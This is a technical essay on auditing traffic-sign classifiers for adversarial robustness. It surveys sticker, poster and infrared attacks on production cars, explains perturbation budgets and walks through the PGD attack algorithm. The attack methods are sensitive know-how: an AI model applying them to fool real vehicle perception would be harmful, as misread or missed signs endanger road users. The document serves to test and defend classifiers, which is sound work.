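A physical attack can stop the system from recognising a real sign, usually with stickers (a hiding attack), or make it report a sign that isn't there (an appearing attack). BSI gives the example of an appearing attack in which the attacker projects a traffic sign onto a building or shows one on an electronic billboard. The classifier may name that sign correctly, and a test of the classifier alone would count the answer as right. Only a test of a larger part of the system can reveal the mistake of treating the image as a road sign.

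*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Most later work attacked research models, so it was unclear whether those attacks would also work on cars on sale. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the fifteen best-selling in the United States.

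They chose three hiding attacks that had already carried over from one research model to another. For each attack, they computed stickers against two publicly available detectors and put the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs. Not every car recognises both signs, so this gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in full sun. Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time.

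In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers had no effect. The other two, both involving the stop sign and the same car, worked on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks on unfamiliar models.

The low average is reassuring about cars in general, but an attacker needs only one attack that works on one common car model. An auditor of the car that failed would have to report that two published attacks kept it from detecting a stop sign every time.

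Appearing attacks have done better. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that resemble street art or advertising, then tested them on two production cars, with ten passes in each scenario. The car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of the passes. The disguise worked less well. Although only 21% of the 121 people surveyed took the image for a real sign, only 41% thought it likely to appear in daily life.

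Some attacks need no disguise because people can't see them. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that displays patterns in near-infrared light, which an attacker could switch on remotely. It reports high success rates against 12 models, with two signs and distances of up to 20 metres. A requirement that covers only visible stickers would miss this attack.

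The distances in a physical test deserve as much attention as the score. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test with two paper bars that covered about 19% of a real 35 mph sign. Four ordinary models read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 photographs, and versions hardened by the paper's training method did so in 12. The improvement is clear, though the sample is small, but the camera was never more than 4.6 metres from the sign. A car at 35 mph covers that distance in less than a third of a second. The attacker also designed the bars against fixed models, not the hardened ones.

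### From a misread sign to a driving error

A camera photographs the same sign many times as the car approaches, so one error may not matter. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that three of the four cars they tested also store a sign once they have detected it. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars still responded as if the sign were there.

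This sign memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let f₁, f₂ and so on be the attack's chance of success in each stretch. A hiding attack has to succeed in all of them and an appearing attack in only one:

- P(hiding) = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m
- P(appearing) = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m)

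If both attacks have a 50% chance of succeeding in each of five stretches, the hiding attack succeeds overall about 3% of the time and the appearing attack about 97%. Averaging over single images would give 50% for both. When Wang, Xie and colleagues applied their formula to one published hiding attack, its success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

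The formula probably underestimates hiding attacks because it treats the stretches as independent. A sticker that works at 20 metres is likely to work at 18 as well. The low speed of the road tests also gave the cars more chances to detect the sign. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, but at 30 mph it takes less than 4.

Memory also does not fully explain the road results. The one car without memory resisted every attack, and the only car that the stickers fooled had it. Wang, Xie and colleagues call memory only one possible major factor.

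A car may recognise the sign in time to brake even without a long memory. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed attacked stop signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often several detectors recognised them. They fed those rates into a driving simulator that included tracking, planning and control. The best attack had a success rate of 71% against its detector, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

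The older attacks failed because they were weak at the distances where the car had to start braking. In one case the car needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 mph, and the detector still recognised the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the whole vehicle, the violation rate rose by around 70%. A car that withstands older attacks may therefore still fail against an attacker who knows how it brakes.

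*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) uses the original result to argue for tests on real hardware, where the car's reaction changes what the camera records next. It also mentions patches on the road surface that made lane-centring systems leave their lane before a driver could react, so some physical attacks do affect the steering.

Map data could provide another check. If the map has a stop sign at a junction and the classifier reports a 100 km/h limit, the mismatch is a reason for the car to slow down. At roadworks, though, the map may be out of date and the new sign may be correct.

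The classifier's failure in the rain therefore does not establish how often a driver would see the wrong sign. Memory and repeated frames could raise the 79%, but repetition won't help much if the same patch of rain or dirt spoils every frame.

### The dispute over digital attacks

The audited classifier's accuracy was even lower against a PGD attack, at about 21%. Alagarswamy and colleagues add that physical attacks are the larger threat in practice and more important to test. Critics go further and doubt that any real attacker works by making small changes to pixel values.

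In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attacker would have to make a change nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. For example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Signs also blow over in the wind, so self-driving cars have to cope with missing ones.

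They also object to the way the test measures small changes. Shifting an image by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most images it is a large change by any of the usual norms. Many methods that protect a classifier against small perturbations also make it less accurate on ordinary images, which are far more common on the road.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) turns the last point into a comparison between an ordinary classifier and a robust one. Let A be the ordinary classifier's accuracy, p the share of inputs that come from attackers and z the accuracy that the robust classifier gives up. The paper assumes that all errors are equally harmful, that every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds and that attacks on the robust one have no effect. The two classifiers then perform equally well when z = A × p.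 If the ordinary classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust classifier has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

On the road, attacks are surely much rarer than 1% but may do more harm than an ordinary error. Suppose one sign in a million carries an attack, and a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error. Under those assumptions, the robust classifier would reduce total harm only if it lost less than a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy, so it would hardly ever be worth building.

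Raff and colleagues consider white-box evasion attacks impractical for most companies, because an attacker with that much access usually has easier options. They recommend other protections first, such as restricting who can use a model and checking a sample of its answers by hand. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives their view some support. It reports no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade network intrusion detection, although that field is very different from road signs.

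They do make exceptions, which may include sign classifiers. They find robust models most useful where a previous breach has exposed the model or where attackers can take the deployed software apart. They also recommend a risk assessment and robustness work for successful firms whose models go into other companies' products. A parts manufacturer that sells classifiers to carmakers could fit that description, and an attacker could get access to the software by buying the car. The risk may be limited so far, because Wang, Xie and colleagues knew of no general method for reverse-engineering commercial sign-recognition systems.

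The cost comparison is also about whether to build a robust classifier, whereas an audit only has to measure how robust a classifier is. Digital attacks have practical advantages for this. A tester needs the classifier, some labelled images and a computer, and a second tester can repeat the attack with the same settings. For their physical tests, Wang, Xie and colleagues needed four cars and an empty car park, and they completed only three runs per combination.

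Even researchers who value these tests can acknowledge their limits. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, describes attacks bounded by a norm as a "toy game" that is useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but does not model real security problems. Raff and colleagues also defend the research on scientific grounds because it helps reveal what a classifier has learned. Ordinary classifiers often rely on correlations that improve accuracy but break easily.

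Berghoff and colleagues provide some evidence that a digital test can reveal a weakness that accuracy hides. Their 97.4% accurate classifier was robust to small L∞ changes on about half of the images, but their 99.0% accurate one was robust on virtually none. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the more fragile model. That model still scored highly under random noise, rotation and uniform brightness changes, so its weakness did not extend to those everyday changes. Both models did very badly with stickers, but two models are too few to tell whether a digital test predicts that.

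The critics have the better argument about what a pass means, because resistance to small pixel changes is weak evidence that a classifier can handle bags, posters or rain. The test is still worth running because it takes little compute and a bad result gives the developer a reason to look further. Small pixel changes should not be the only worst case in an audit, and a classifier that passes should still be tested with stickers.

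### A procedure for choosing

The operational design domain is a good place to start because it sets out the conditions in which the system has to work, such as roads, weather and light. For each condition, whoever writes the requirement asks what could make a sign hard to read. Berghoff and colleagues considered the time of day, the season and the weather, then signs that are tilted, partly hidden or damaged, and cameras that are dirty or worn. Their tests added direct sunlight and very low brightness as specific weak points. An assistant that works only on motorways in daylight would have a shorter list.

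The next step is to state what access each attacker has. A passer-by can put up a sticker or a poster. Someone who owns the same car model can also test several designs and keep the one that works. Someone who can change pixel values inside the car already controls part of its electronics and could perhaps send a false sign directly to the display. A more robust classifier would not prevent that, because it is a matter for the vehicle's cyber security.

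Each disturbance on the list then gets its own requirement. For the traffic-sign assistant, the result might look like this:

| Disturbance | Reason to include it | What to test | Strength to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | Common in Germany | Classifier, with its cropping code | Millimetres an hour |
| Sunlight on part of the sign | A known weak point | Classifier, with its cropping code | Range of brightness across the sign |
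| Rain at dusk | Combined conditions can cause extra errors | Classifier, with its cropping code | Rainfall and light level together |
| Stickers on a real sign | Anyone at the roadside can do it | Whole assistant, at normal driving speeds | Share of the sign covered, and who designed the stickers |
| Posters or projections of signs | Sign memory makes false signs last | Whole assistant, at normal driving speeds | Size, brightness and distance |
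| Small changes to pixel values | A cheap check for fragile features | Classifier alone | ε, with its norm and pixel scale |

Each row of the table can use a different measure. Accuracy suits the rain test, but for posters the auditor should count how often the assistant displays a sign that doesn't exist. The table leaves out missing or covered stop signs because no classifier can read them. If the car acts on signs by itself, that hazard needs a requirement for the vehicle.

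The auditor should give a separate verdict for each row, so that a high score in the rain can't make up for a low one in strong sun. The author also needs to give a written reason for leaving any hazard off the list, since the audit will provide no evidence about it.

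## Setting the perturbation budget

Alagarswamy and colleagues report that a PGD attack with "a perturbation budget of 0.3" cut the traffic-sign classifier's accuracy to about 21%, so the classifier failed. They do not give the norm or the pixel scale for the 0.3. Depending on these, the budget could have let the attacker erase the number from many of the signs, or allowed only changes that hardly anyone would see.

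Related BSI documents are somewhat more precise. In 2021, Berghoff and colleagues had already named two norms for their pixel tests, L∞ and L0, which counts how many values change, but they left the exact bounds to a separate technical report. BSI's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022) ties the perturbation budget to a stated norm in a chapter that three of the audit's authors co-wrote. But its experiments on chest X-rays use "8/255" in one place and "Linf = 5" in another, without stating the scale. The 5 almost certainly means grey levels out of 255, because on a scale from 0 to 1 a budget of 5 would let the attacker replace the whole image.

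### What 0.3 could mean

The most natural reading is an L∞ budget on a scale from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues, whom the audit paper cites for the attack, used this budget on handwritten digits. On a pixel scale from 0 to 255, it equals 76.5, almost ten times the budget of 8 that researchers usually use for small colour photographs.

Many programs, though, normalise the image before the network receives it, by subtracting a mean from each value and dividing by a standard deviation σ. BSI normalised its X-rays with a mean of 0.5 and a σ of 0.25, so one unit on the normalised scale equals 0.25 on the original one. If the 0.3 applied on the normalised scale, it would permit a change of 0.3 × 0.25 × 255, or about 19 grey levels. Colour images often have a separate σ for each channel, so the same ε can permit slightly different changes in red, green and blue.

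Under the L2 norm, the average change to each value also depends on how many values the image has. An attacker who uses the whole budget ε on an image with n values makes a root-mean-square change of ε/√n. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so an L2 budget of 0.3 allows a root-mean-square change of 0.0054, or about 1.4 grey levels. (The attacker could instead change a single value by 76 levels.) Berghoff and colleagues resized their sign images to 32 by 32 pixels for one network and 299 by 299 for the other. At the larger size, the same budget allows a root-mean-square change of only about 0.15 levels.

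| Reading of "0.3" | Permitted change in grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|
| L∞, scale 0 to 1 | Up to 76.5 for every value |
| L∞, normalised with σ = 0.25 | Up to 19 for every value |
| L∞, scale 0 to 255 | Up to 0.3, which disappears when the program rounds to whole levels |
| L2, scale 0 to 1, 32 × 32 colour image | 1.4 (root mean square) |
| L2, scale 0 to 1, 299 × 299 colour image | 0.15 (root mean square) |

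The score casts some doubt on the first reading. BSI attacked an undefended X-ray classifier with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at L∞ budgets of 4, 8 and 15. After five steps, the classifier's accuracy was close to zero at all three budgets. If those budgets are in grey levels, it would be odd for an undefended sign classifier to keep 21% accuracy at a budget of 76. X-rays and road signs differ, so this is only weak evidence, but it suggests that the 0.3 stood for something smaller or that the attack was weak. The full project report or the toolbox's code may settle the question, but an auditor who had only the published verdict could not repeat the test.

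### Where the standard budgets come from

Three L∞ budgets recur in the research, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

- 0.3 for MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits
- 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles
- 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes

The first two became standard through Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper, which gives no derivation for either. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. According to *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), all such limits are meant to preserve the meaning of the image. Whether a given limit does so depends on the images.

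MNIST can tolerate a large budget because its digits are nearly pure white on pure black. A budget of 0.3 lets a white pixel fall from 1 to 0.7 at most and a black pixel rise from 0 to 0.3, so a network can recover most of the original digit by treating values above 0.5 as white and values below as black. This doesn't work on a photograph of a road sign, where the white of the sign may be 0.9 in sunshine and 0.4 at dusk. Researchers' use of 0.3 for digits therefore doesn't justify using it for signs.

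The value 8/255 has been reused in the same way. BSI adopted it as a limit for one group of X-ray experiments and left other values to future work. According to the same study, results from the three benchmarks don't carry over easily to new data, because the point at which a change becomes visible depends on the images and the viewer.

The advantage of a conventional budget is that an auditor can compare the result with published ones. If a sign classifier scores 20% at a budget where well-defended classifiers of similar images score 70%, the developer needs to explain the difference. This makes 8/255 a useful reference point, but someone still has to show that it suits road signs.

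### A ceiling from the contrast of the sign

People can read a sign because the figure on it is darker or lighter than the ground. Call the brightness of the figure a and that of the ground b, so that the contrast is c = |a − b|. An attacker who moves both to the midpoint changes each value by c/2, and the figure disappears. An L∞ budget of half the contrast is therefore enough to erase the figure. At ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, this applies to every sign with a contrast of 0.6 or less. (In a colour image, the channel with the largest contrast decides.)

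A budget above c/2 lets the attacker write a different number. Suppose the digits of a 30 sign have a brightness of 0.2 and the background 0.6, so the contrast c is 0.4. With a budget ε of 0.3, the attacker can lighten the old digits to 0.5, darken the background to 0.5 and draw new digits at 0.3. The result is a clean 50 sign, a bit faint but legible, with a contrast of 0.2 (2ε − c in general). The test would count the answer "50" as an error even though the altered image shows a 50.

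The same argument applies to any two classes. Let d be the L∞ distance between an image of one class and an image of another. If ε is at least d/2, the image halfway between them lies within the budget of both. Any label the classifier gives that image is wrong for at least one of the two, so no classifier can pass on both. A 30 sign and a 50 sign in identical conditions differ only in the first digit, by the full contrast c, so the ceiling on ε is again c/2.

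Distance between classes is an attractive basis for a budget because a tester can calculate this ceiling without asking anybody. However, two real photographs of different signs also differ in light, position and background, so the raw distance between them is much too large. Aligning the images first helps, but a test set holds only some of the possible images, and a closer pair may exist that nobody photographed. A measured distance can therefore overstate the ceiling but not understate it.

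For signs, a simpler check is to count the test images with a contrast of 2ε or less. At ε = 8/255, these are only the signs with a contrast of up to 16 grey levels, which a driver would struggle to read anyway. At ε = 0.3, they are all the signs with a contrast of up to 153 levels, probably including many photographed in shade or at dusk. If the auditors did use 0.3 on this scale, part of the 79% error rate may come from images that no longer showed the sign.

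### Images whose true label changes

A budget below half the contrast can still be too large. MNIST digits have a contrast of about 1, so the ceiling is about 0.5, but Tramèr and colleagues found that people's answers change at budgets well below that.

They drew 100 digits at random from the MNIST test set. For each one, a program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the budget. They also altered some images by hand. Several people then labelled each result, and the alteration counted as a success if more than 70% of them agreed on a new digit. With a budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the images and the manual method on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. None of the unaltered digits changed label.

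A likely explanation is that the attacker can change a digit by adding strokes, without erasing any. A grey stroke of 0.3 on a black background is easy to see, and it can close the gaps in a 3 to make an 8. The same should work on a road sign, where strokes 0.3 darker than the white background could turn a 30 into an 80. So an L∞ budget of 0.3 is probably too large even for a sign in perfect light.

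Too large a budget can also reward a classifier for missing real changes to an image. Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could alter its correct answer. On images they altered within that budget, the classifier agreed with people in 60% of cases when the changes were automated and 12% when they were manual, the latter being close to chance. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep answering "3" even when the picture had become a 5. The more robust a model was in the usual sense, the more often it disagreed with people on these images. Even models hardened against changes below 0.1 did worse on them than undefended models.

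An audit with too large a budget therefore rewards classifiers for ignoring changes that alter the true label. A sign classifier trained to pass at a budget of 0.3 may be unable to tell a faint 80 from a 30. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises researchers to choose budget sizes carefully and to ask people wherever the true label becomes unclear.

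*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for colour photographs. The researchers trained CIFAR-10 classifiers of many sizes to resist L∞ changes of 8/255, using up to 300 million artificial images. They then fitted curves to predict how accuracy grows with data and computing power. Their best model was 74% accurate under AutoAttack, and the curves level off near 90% no matter how much computing power is used.

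The team then showed people attacked images that had fooled this best model. They estimate that people would also get only about 90% of all the attacked images right, because about 10% no longer fit their original label. For example, one image originally showed a horse, but people no longer called it one after the attack. If all of those images are among the 26% that the model got wrong, more than a third of its errors should not count as errors.

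This was a small study, and CIFAR-10 photographs are so coarse that some are hard to recognise even before an attack. The attack also targeted a hardened model, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on hardened networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Traffic signs are much more distinctive than small pictures of horses and deer, so fewer of them should change label at 8/255, though some still might. If 10% of the attacked images no longer show the original sign, a classifier that reads those images correctly cannot meet a pass mark above 90%.

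### Noticing a change and misreading the sign

Many human studies test whether people notice changes to an image, rather than whether they would now label it differently. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared 31 pairs of original and attacked photographs and rated how different they looked. The average rating stayed below 2 for budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels and rose above 2.5 for 16 and 32. The study left out smaller budgets because a screen rounds them away.

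The trials in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) point to a lower limit. People were poor at detecting small perturbations but much better at 8/255, which the paper suggests may be too noticeable for a truly successful attack. BSI, however, found changes of up to 8/255 invisible in every X-ray it inspected. These results are compatible because the images, attacks and viewers all differed, but they show that it isn't safe for a requirement to state that 8/255 is imperceptible without checking this on the images in question.

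For a traffic-sign assistant, it matters little whether a person would notice the perturbation. No one looks at the image between the camera and the classifier, so a conspicuous haze would fool the system just as well as a hidden one. The budget has to keep the sign readable, and people can often read a sign even after obvious tampering. Visibility matters more when a person checks the input, as when a radiologist sees the same X-ray as the software.

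Viewing time affects the answers too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that changes computed against neural networks also pushed people towards the attacker's chosen class when they saw the image only briefly. The effect was significant for quick answers but not for slow ones. Drivers read signs at a glance, so a sign-labelling study should limit viewing time, or it will overestimate how well drivers would read the same images.

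Human labelling is the most direct way to justify a budget, because it tests the assumption that the budget rests on. It has long been practical. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports that 349 people recruited online could still recognise the overwhelming majority of altered MNIST digits. In that paper ε is the share of pixels changed, with a limit of 14.29%, so the symbol needs a definition. BSI calls human labelling laborious, and the result also depends on which images people are shown. If they see only the output of one attack on one classifier, they won't see the images that a person could make by trying to change the sign itself. Those images can be far worse, as the jump from 37% to 88% at 0.4 shows.

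A study for the sign classifier could use a few hundred images spread over all 43 classes, each altered at budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels. Half of the altered images would come from the attack and half from attempts to turn each sign into the one it most resembles. The ceiling for the audit is the largest budget at which nearly everyone still gives the original label. Before starting, the team should remove any image that people can't label unaltered.

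### Why equal norms can look unequal

None of these studies can produce a budget that is exactly right for every image, because a norm measures the size of the changes but not their arrangement. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfinch. They replaced the bird with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. When they instead added random noise with the same norm to the original, the goldfinch was still clearly visible.

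Suppose that, in a grey image of a sign measuring 32 by 32 pixels, it takes 30 pixels, each darkened by 0.6, to turn a 3 into an 8. The L2 norm of this change is 0.6 × √30, or about 3.3. A change with the same norm, spread evenly over all 1,024 pixels, alters each pixel by 0.10, or 26 grey levels. If that change is random speckle, the picture looks grainy, but anyone can still read the 3.

The L∞ norm has the same weakness. Brightening every pixel by 26 levels looks like a slightly longer exposure, while changing only the pixels in the shape of another digit by 26 levels produces a faint second number, yet both changes have the same L∞ norm. Shifting the image slightly is hard to notice but gives a large L∞ norm.

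Tramèr and colleagues prove that replacing the norm with a measure that matches human judgement exactly is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Under a measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a program could label any new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled one, so the classifier under audit would no longer be needed. In practice, whoever writes the requirement has to accept a crude norm, keep the budget small enough that the norm's mismatch with human judgement matters little, and test rotations, shifts and stickers separately.

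### Noise, cost and the needs of the use case

Camera noise gives a lower limit for the budget. Two photographs of the same sign, taken a moment apart from the same spot, differ slightly in almost every pixel. If a difference of that size can change a classifier's answer, the answer depends on details that the camera can't reliably capture. Compression also alters pixels slightly. A tester can measure camera noise by photographing a still sign many times, and the effect of compression by saving and reloading the images in the format the car uses.

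Converting the measurement into an L∞ budget takes some care because the norm depends on the largest change to any single value. Suppose the noise in each value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels. The largest deviation among the 3,072 values of a small colour image will typically be around 7 levels. An ε of 2/255 would therefore exclude nearly all real noise of this kind, while 8/255 would include most of it.

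The objection to this method is that noise, unlike an attack, is random. A random pattern almost never lines up with the direction that raises the classifier's error most. For example, the more accurate of Berghoff and colleagues' two sign classifiers was robust to random noise but hardly ever to L∞ changes. Passing at a noise-sized budget is therefore a much stricter condition than robustness to noise. The noise measurement supports the size of the budget, but it doesn't show that the camera will ever produce the attacker's pattern.

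The attacker's effort or expense is a poor basis for a pixel budget, because someone who can alter the image inside the car by 2 levels can just as easily alter it by 200. (Whether anyone would go to that trouble is a matter for the choice of worst case.) Effort or expense becomes a sensible measure when bigger changes require more of it, as with a larger poster or, in many applications without images, a larger payment.

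The needs of the use case affect the budget, ε, less than people might expect. If a function is more dangerous, such as a sign reader that controls the brakes, that is a good reason to require a higher pass mark and test more images. But the danger of a mistake doesn't change how much a picture of a 30 sign can be altered before it stops being one, and a budget above that limit makes the test wrong rather than stricter.

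The use case can determine the range of images that the classifier must classify. If the assistant has to work at dusk, someone can measure the contrast of signs at dusk. Suppose the faintest sign it must recognise has a contrast of 0.2. The ceiling is then 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, and the labelling study will probably lower it further. With noise at around 7 levels, the defensible range might run from 7 to 15. The conventional 8/255 falls within that range, which would be a much better reason to use it than convention alone.

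### Budgets where there are no pixels

A fraud detector receives a table of features such as the payment amount and the type of phone used. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a change from an Android phone to an iPhone. It makes no sense to ask whether this change is imperceptible, and no norm can measure it. It also doesn't matter whether the altered payment resembles the original, because the attack succeeds if the fraudster gets $2,000 past the detector.

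They therefore replace distance with cost. A function c(x, x′) gives the cost of changing the original entry x into x′. The attacker may make any feasible change with c(x, x′) ≤ ε, where ε is now an amount of money. The cost can depend on the direction of the change, since raising a figure may be harder than lowering it, and the costs of several changes add up.

A fixed amount of money treats all attacks as equally worthwhile, so Kireev and colleagues add a second version. The attacker earns a gain g from a successful attack and goes ahead only if the gain minus the cost is at least some margin τ. When the gain doesn't depend on how the attacker disguises the entry, each entry has its own budget:

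ε(x) = g(x) − τ

A fraudster who requires a $50 margin would spend up to $150 to get a $200 payment through and up to $1,950 for a $2,000 one. This matters for defences because, in experiments on three datasets, training a detector with the same budget for every entry could make it weaker against attackers who valued some entries more than others.

Estimating the attacker's costs is the hard part, but the auditor only needs a lower bound. If the detector withstands every attack that costs $150 or less at the lowest plausible prices, it also withstands an attacker with $150 who faces higher prices. The auditor can justify a cost estimate by looking up the price of a second-hand phone or a stolen account, but has no similar way to justify a perturbation bound such as 8/255.

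For text, the budget is usually a number of edits, such as characters inserted, deleted or replaced, or words swapped for synonyms. A count of edits has the same weakness as a pixel norm. Deleting "not" from "this is not safe" takes one edit and reverses the meaning, while ten spelling mistakes may leave it intact. A usable requirement has to state which edits are permitted and how many, and people should check a sample of the edited texts.

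In network traffic, the perturbation budget depends mainly on which changes are permitted. An attacker who wants to hide an intrusion can add padding to packets, delay them or send extra ones. He can't remove the part that carries out the attack or break the protocol, because then the intrusion would fail. The features also depend on one another, so adding padding raises both the total bytes and the average packet size. A test that changes each feature separately, within some ε, would include traffic that no computer could send.

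### One binding value and a curve

An audit needs a single ε to reach a verdict, and the author of the requirement should fix it, like the pass mark, before anyone runs the test. The value also needs everything that the 0.3 lacked. For the sign classifier, a complete statement could read:

> Before normalisation, each of the 3,072 colour values of the resized 32 × 32 image may change by at most 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. All values must stay between 0 and 1.

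The words "resized" and "before normalisation" specify where in the processing pipeline the attacker changes the image. Cropping and resizing could weaken a change made to the original camera image.

The tester should report accuracy over a range of budgets as well as at the binding value. Berghoff and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget as a refinement of single robustness scores, and BSI drew such plots for its X-ray classifiers. The following invented figures show why these plots are useful.

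| L∞ budget in grey levels | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 99% | 95% | 91% | 40% | 5% |
| Classifier B | 96% | 93% | 89% | 78% | 45% |

With a binding budget of 4 levels and a pass mark of 90%, A passes and B fails. But when the budget doubles to 8, A collapses while B loses only 11 points. The curve shows that the verdict depends heavily on choosing 4 rather than 8, which matters if the evidence for that choice is weak. The verdict must still follow the fixed budget, or the requirement would be worthless, but a carmaker choosing between the two classifiers might well prefer B.

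The curve also helps catch mistakes in the test. At ε = 0 it has to match the ordinary accuracy on the same images. It should never rise, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one permits. If it does rise, the attack missed something. At an L∞ budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then get more than one class right, which is 2.3% of a sample with equal numbers from 43 classes. If the measured accuracy at 0.5 is still 20%, either the attack is failing or the tester is wrong about the scale. Two or three extra points on either side of 0.3 would have helped show which kind of 0.3 the 2023 audit had used.

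Some attacks look for the smallest change that makes the classifier fail on each image, rather than searching within a fixed budget, so one run produces the whole curve. Accuracy at any ε is the share of all tested images that the classifier reads correctly and that need a change larger than ε to make it fail. BSI also suggests looking at results for individual images, since an average can hide the worst ones. For signs, this would show whether the images that fail at 2 levels are a random mix or nearly all stop signs.

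## Running the projected gradient descent test

Once the requirement fixes ε, the tester must find out whether any change within that budget fools the classifier. The tester cannot try every change. If each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image may move by up to 8 grey levels in either direction, the number of permitted images has nearly 3,800 digits. PGD searches these images quickly by following the slope of the model's error, but it can miss adversarial examples, and a bad search makes a fragile classifier look robust.

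### The algorithm

PGD needs white-box access, because it uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout. For an image x with correct label y, the tester's program does the following:

1. It adds a random amount between −ε and ε to each value, so the search starts at a random point inside the budget.
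2. It computes the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. It raises each value by α where the gradient is positive and lowers it by α where the gradient is negative. The number α is the step size.
4. It moves any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and any value below 0 or above 1 back into the pixel range. This is the projection.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
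6. It restarts from a new random point. If any run makes the classifier give a wrong answer, the image counts as an error.

Steps 2 to 4 fit into one formula, in which θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and Π for the projection:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) )

The formula uses only the sign of the gradient because an L∞ budget lets every value change by the full ε, however little it contributes. With an L2 budget, the program instead moves along the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε. (The attack climbs the loss, despite its name. The "descent" is on the negative of the loss.)

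Mądry and colleagues took the attack from a problem about training:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

An auditor only needs the inner part, the maximum, which is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change δ that raises the loss most on one image. The outer part is the developer's problem of choosing parameters that keep this worst loss low on average. Solving it by training on attacked images is called adversarial training.

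Nobody can be sure that PGD has found the true maximum of a deep network's loss, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had similar heights, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD is the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

### An example by hand

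For example, a classifier might take three grey pixel values and compute the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.9. It labels the image "stop sign" if the score is above 0. The image (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) shows a stop sign and scores 0.3, so the label is correct.

The loss rises when the score falls, so the attack lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second. In this example, α is 0.05, ε is 0.1, and the attack starts from the original image to keep the arithmetic simple.

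| Step | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.300 | Stop sign |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.125 | Stop sign |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.050 | Something else |

A third step would move the pixels to (0.45, 0.35, 0.25), but the projection puts them back at (0.50, 0.30, 0.30), so the score stays at −0.05.

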